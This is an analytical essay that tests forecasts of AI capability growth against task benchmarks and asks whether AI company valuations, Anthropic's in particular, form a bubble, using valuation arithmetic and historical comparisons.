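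A model's time horizon at 50% success is still a poor guide to what an employee could hand over to it. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Unless the employee knows beforehand which tasks GPT-5 will get right, someone must check all its work. Its horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when the model came out. METR's tasks also come with complete instructions, and METR compares models with a capable newcomer, who would be slower than someone familiar with the project.

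OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives less flattering figures from inside the company. In October 2026, according to The Rundown AI, agents working without help completed 35% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Agents were therefore still failing most of these tasks months after Schrittwieser's deadline, though none would take a person more than a working day. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% success, extrapolations of METR's measure give horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's own data do. Such comparisons need care because some delegated tasks may be impossible, and researchers delegate harder ones as models improve. But anyone who took "work autonomously for a full day" to mean that a model could be left alone to finish the work would have been disappointed.

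Schrittwieser's second forecast was that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. On GDPval, this was nearly true when he made it. Paid work is a harder test. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

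That is about four doublings in a year, and the score can double only once more before it reaches its limit. The score also means that the professional still did better on most projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. With a few weeks left, the second forecast is true if matching experts means scoring well on GDPval, and false if it means being able to replace them.

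The third prediction is that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027. Some forecasters now consider this cautious. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that during 2027 AI will probably become good enough at AI research that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They changed their minds largely because of METR's report on Anthropic.

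## A plateau in capabilities and a bubble in prices

METR published its report on faster progress at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Two weeks later, Anthropic's shares, which the company had sold at $83, opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50. By 24 November they had fallen below $83. *AI's great divergence* (Basu, 2026), published on the morning of the listing, described AI progress speeding up while the industry struggled with scandal and financial turmoil. Schrittwieser concludes from steady progress that talk of a bubble is mistaken, but his reasoning does not allow for share prices falling while progress speeds up.

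### What a share is worth

Anyone who calls the market a bubble needs some idea of the price that a share's future earnings justify. This is roughly the sum of the profits the share will bring its owner, with later profits counting for less:

V = E₁/(1 + r) + E₂/(1 + r)² + E₃/(1 + r)³ + …

E₁ and E₂ are the profits in the first and second years, and r is the yearly return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. In a bubble, people pay far more than V because they expect to sell for even more. IE University cites the economist Robert Shiller on the resulting feedback, in which rising prices make people expect further rises and so attract more buyers.

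Nobody can look V up, because it depends on profits many years away. Briefly's *Are we in an AI bubble?* reports that the Nobel laureate Eugene Fama once said the word bubble "drives me nuts" and challenged other economists to predict the next one.

AI capabilities don't appear in the formula, and they raise profits only if customers find a use for them and pay more than the cost of supplying them. Investors can also read METR's chart, so today's share prices already reflect some expected progress. Further progress shows that a share was cheap only if that progress brings in more profit than the share's buyers expected.

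### Four combinations

The plateau claim and the bubble claim can therefore be true or false independently. History offers a rough example of each combination:

| | Prices justified | Prices too high |
|---|---|---|
| Technology keeps improving | Google at its 2004 listing | Dot-com companies in March 2000 |
| Technology stalls | Microsoft's office software | AI companies of the 1980s |

The Nasdaq index rose more than fivefold between 1995 and March 2000. In the dot-com crash that followed, it lost nearly 80% of its value, and it stayed below its old high for 15 years, according to The Daily Star's *There’s no such thing as a ‘good’ bubble*. Over those 15 years, the number of internet users grew from about 400 million to 3.2 billion, according to the International Telecommunication Union. An investor who extrapolated the growth in internet use in March 2000 would have been right but could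 still have lost most of their money. Even Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%. EconoFact calls this a "profitability bust", in which the economic gains are real but investors can't capture enough of them to recover their investment.

Google's investors did capture them. The company was worth about $23 billion when it listed in 2004, and ten years later its annual profit was more than half that sum. The AI companies of the 1980s, which Stuart Russell had in mind in the Financial Times, disappointed both users and investors.

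Capabilities could also plateau without a bubble in prices. Word processors and spreadsheets could do most of what people wanted by the late 1990s, and Microsoft has kept earning money from them since. If AI progress stopped, the leading companies could similarly stop paying to train new models and keep selling the ones they have, although rivals would soon catch up and undercut them.

METR's time horizons and GDPval help to choose between the rows of the table. Choosing between the columns takes revenues, costs and prices.

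### The bubble talk of 2025

Several of the people warning of a bubble that autumn would have accepted most of what Schrittwieser said about progress. In August 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that investors as a whole were "overexcited" about AI, but also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. He almost certainly knew about the exponential trend, since his company was helping to produce it.

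Shah's *AI’s bubble watch* reports the Bank of England's warning that valuations were, on some measures, "comparable to the peak of the dot com bubble". Five companies then made up 30% of the S&P 500. CEIBS's *AI Bubble* notes that a Goldman Sachs report published on the same day in October reached a different conclusion. Both institutions could assess valuations without deciding whether GPT-5 was a disappointment.

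The most widely repeated figure, that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report from the NANDA project at MIT. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. The sample was small and unsystematic, and the researchers relied on what people told them rather than on company accounts.

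The number is also easy to misread. Of the organisations in the study, 60% had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use. So about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% without a tool in regular use had never run one. About 40% of organisations had deployed ordinary chatbots. The report attributes the failures to tools that don't learn from their users. That is a criticism of the products of 2025, so Schrittwieser could fairly object to anyone who infers from the number that AI will never pay.

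Ed Zitron, a technology writer whom an interviewer for the Carnegie Endowment called "the OG AI bubble guy", makes a financial case that AI is a bubble. In July 2025 he calculated that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Tesla would have spent more than $560 billion on AI in two years, for about $35 billion of revenue. Zitron also thinks little of the technology, but spending sixteen dollars for every dollar of revenue would worry even an investor who thought highly of it. The weakness of the comparison is that data centres last for years and the revenue was growing fast. In a later interview, Newcomer's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic*, he was still asking where the return on investment would come from.

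A working paper by the economist Storm does rely partly on a plateau, arguing that scaling "must fail" and that the data-centre bubble will therefore pop. That argument fails if scaling succeeds. But Storm also argues that $5 trillion of planned investment won't pay off, and that specialised chips may be economically obsolete within two or three years. Those objections still apply if progress continues, and the one about chips depends on it, since chips become obsolete that quickly only when better ones replace them.

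### What an insider knows

Schrittwieser discussed the subject again on the MAD Podcast on 23 October 2025. He said that talk of bubbles seemed "very divorced from what was happening in frontier labs", where he saw no slowdown. According to *Quote*, a page about the interview by the consultancy Global Advisors, he also made a distinction that is missing from the essay, between the leading labs, which have solid revenue, and the wider AI market, which might be overvalued. This is the consultancy's paraphrase and Schrittwieser may have put it differently, but if it is accurate, he and Altman hardly disagreed.

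In the interview he said that the length of task a model could do was doubling every three to four months, about twice as fast as the trend in his essay. As an insider he sees results before the public does, which gives his claim some weight. METR's best estimates have since supported his claim, doubling every two and a half months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months later. Even the low end of METR's range for Opus 4.6 gives a doubling every five months.

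Learning Library's *AI's Exponential Rise Defies Bubble Narrative*, a video transcript, offers another reason to believe Schrittwieser. The presenter says Altman has a pile of equity and an incentive to talk up AI, whereas people like Schrittwieser are just researchers. This contrast is nearly backwards, because Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, while Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock. Schrittwieser therefore probably gains when investors think highly of the company. The presenter also puts data-centre spending "to the side", looks only at the progress of the models, and finds no evidence of a bubble, but a bubble in prices would hardly show up there.

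Insiders have misled investors about exponential growth before. In the late 1990s, people at the telecoms company WorldCom said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly 13-fold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic had grown that fast only briefly, in the mid-1990s, and was by then doubling about once a year. Telecoms companies laid far more cable than anyone needed, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

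Schrittwieser's claims about capabilities are easier to verify than his claims about valuations, because METR can test the models itself. Even if he knows how well the next model writes software, he doesn't know what a competitor will charge for something similar a year later.

### Anthropic's accounts

The best evidence for the distinction he reportedly drew between the labs and the wider market came a year later from his employer, Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its revenue from customers had doubled about every 100 days, the rate WorldCom falsely claimed for internet traffic.

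But Anthropic's revenue growth was slowing. Revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, so its doubling time lengthened from just over two months to more than five. The quarterly increase also shrank in dollars, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Two quarters are too few to show where growth is heading. Still, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than ever over much the same period, so revenue doesn't follow capabilities month by month.

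Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than under long contracts, but also cited $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, it made a profit, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%.

To escape the expensive short-term contracts, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150–175 billion of expected computing payments outside that total. These commitments connect the two claims that Schrittwieser treated as one. A plateau in capabilities could slow Anthropic's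 sales while it still owed these payments, so a plateau is one way a bubble could burst, though not the only one.

At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). That is 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If its buyers want a return of 10% a year, the company would have to be worth $2.8 trillion in five years. If by then it is a mature company that keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and trades at 25 times its profits, it would need revenue of about $450 billion a year. To reach that, its revenue, which has just grown by 47% in a single quarter, would have to grow by 46% a year for five years.

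If competition instead holds the profit margin to 10%, the same share price requires revenue to grow by 75% a year to $1.1 trillion, more than Walmart or Amazon has ever taken in a year. Capabilities could follow the same curve in both cases.

### Cheaper AI

The margin is hard to predict because AI gets cheaper so quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If sellers pass on the whole saving, customers have to buy 13 times as much of the same capability each year to keep revenue level. They may well buy that much, since many uses that are too expensive today become worthwhile at a thirteenth of the price.

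So far the leading companies have avoided most of this squeeze by selling newer and better models. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which is small compared with the growth in its revenue. But a company that relies on new models has to keep paying to train them, and each one earns a premium only until rivals match it. Faster progress brings in customers, but it can also shorten that period by making each model obsolete sooner.

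It may wear out the equipment too. About a third of AI capital spending goes into short-lived assets such as graphics chips, according to an essay by Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren cited in the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI's double bubble trouble*. By contrast, the railway companies that went bankrupt in the 1870s left tracks that others could use for decades.

### The debate in late 2026

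By late 2026 the main dispute was whether customers would pay enough for AI to cover the cost of building it, which is what Global Rift means by a payback problem. Few people doubted that customers wanted AI. Ma (2026), in *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*, cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and earn a 12% return. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter pace, it would total less than $300 billion by then.

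Investors disagreed about the warning signs. Shares in CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out computing power, had fallen sharply in October. The strategist Dan Greenhaus told CNBC that for three years people had treated every sign of weakness as the end of the boom, but the market had gone on to reach new highs. He regarded CoreWeave as one of the riskiest companies in the sector and a poor guide to the rest. But in January, the investment firm GMO (2026) had said that a collapse in the most speculative stocks was one of the signs of a major market top, and that no such collapse was visible yet.

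Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while three brokers remained positive. The fall came during a wider sell-off. Nvidia lost about 14% on 20 November, but Singh (2026) notes in *Anthropic's $83 IPO* that Nvidia was also facing a reported accounting investigation. Prices can fall for many reasons, so a bad week doesn't prove that they had been too high.

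Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, are much more confident, putting the probability of an AI bubble at 97%. The figure comes from a study in which economists at London Business School and Cambridge used language models to go through some 796,000 articles from The Economist and score those on financial markets for signs of speculation. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, reports that the same method gives 94% for the period before the dot-com crash. But Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) reports that two alternative models in the study give a current probability of only about 40%.

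The method measures how alarmed journalists are, and Schrittwieser thinks journalists misunderstand exponential growth. If he is right, they would sound alarmed whether or not there was a bubble, so the study can't settle the dispute without independent evidence about earnings.

Such evidence would include AI companies' profits after the full cost of computing. If those rise quickly enough to meet something like Gartner's target, and old chips keep earning their owners a decent rent, then the bubble commentators were wrong. The case for a bubble gets stronger if price cuts cancel out the gains from higher sales, or if companies start to cancel or renegotiate their commitments. The source of the revenue also matters, because sales that a supplier helps to finance are weaker evidence of demand than sales to a hospital or a bank. Nvidia, for example, owns shares in CoreWeave, which buys its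 chips.
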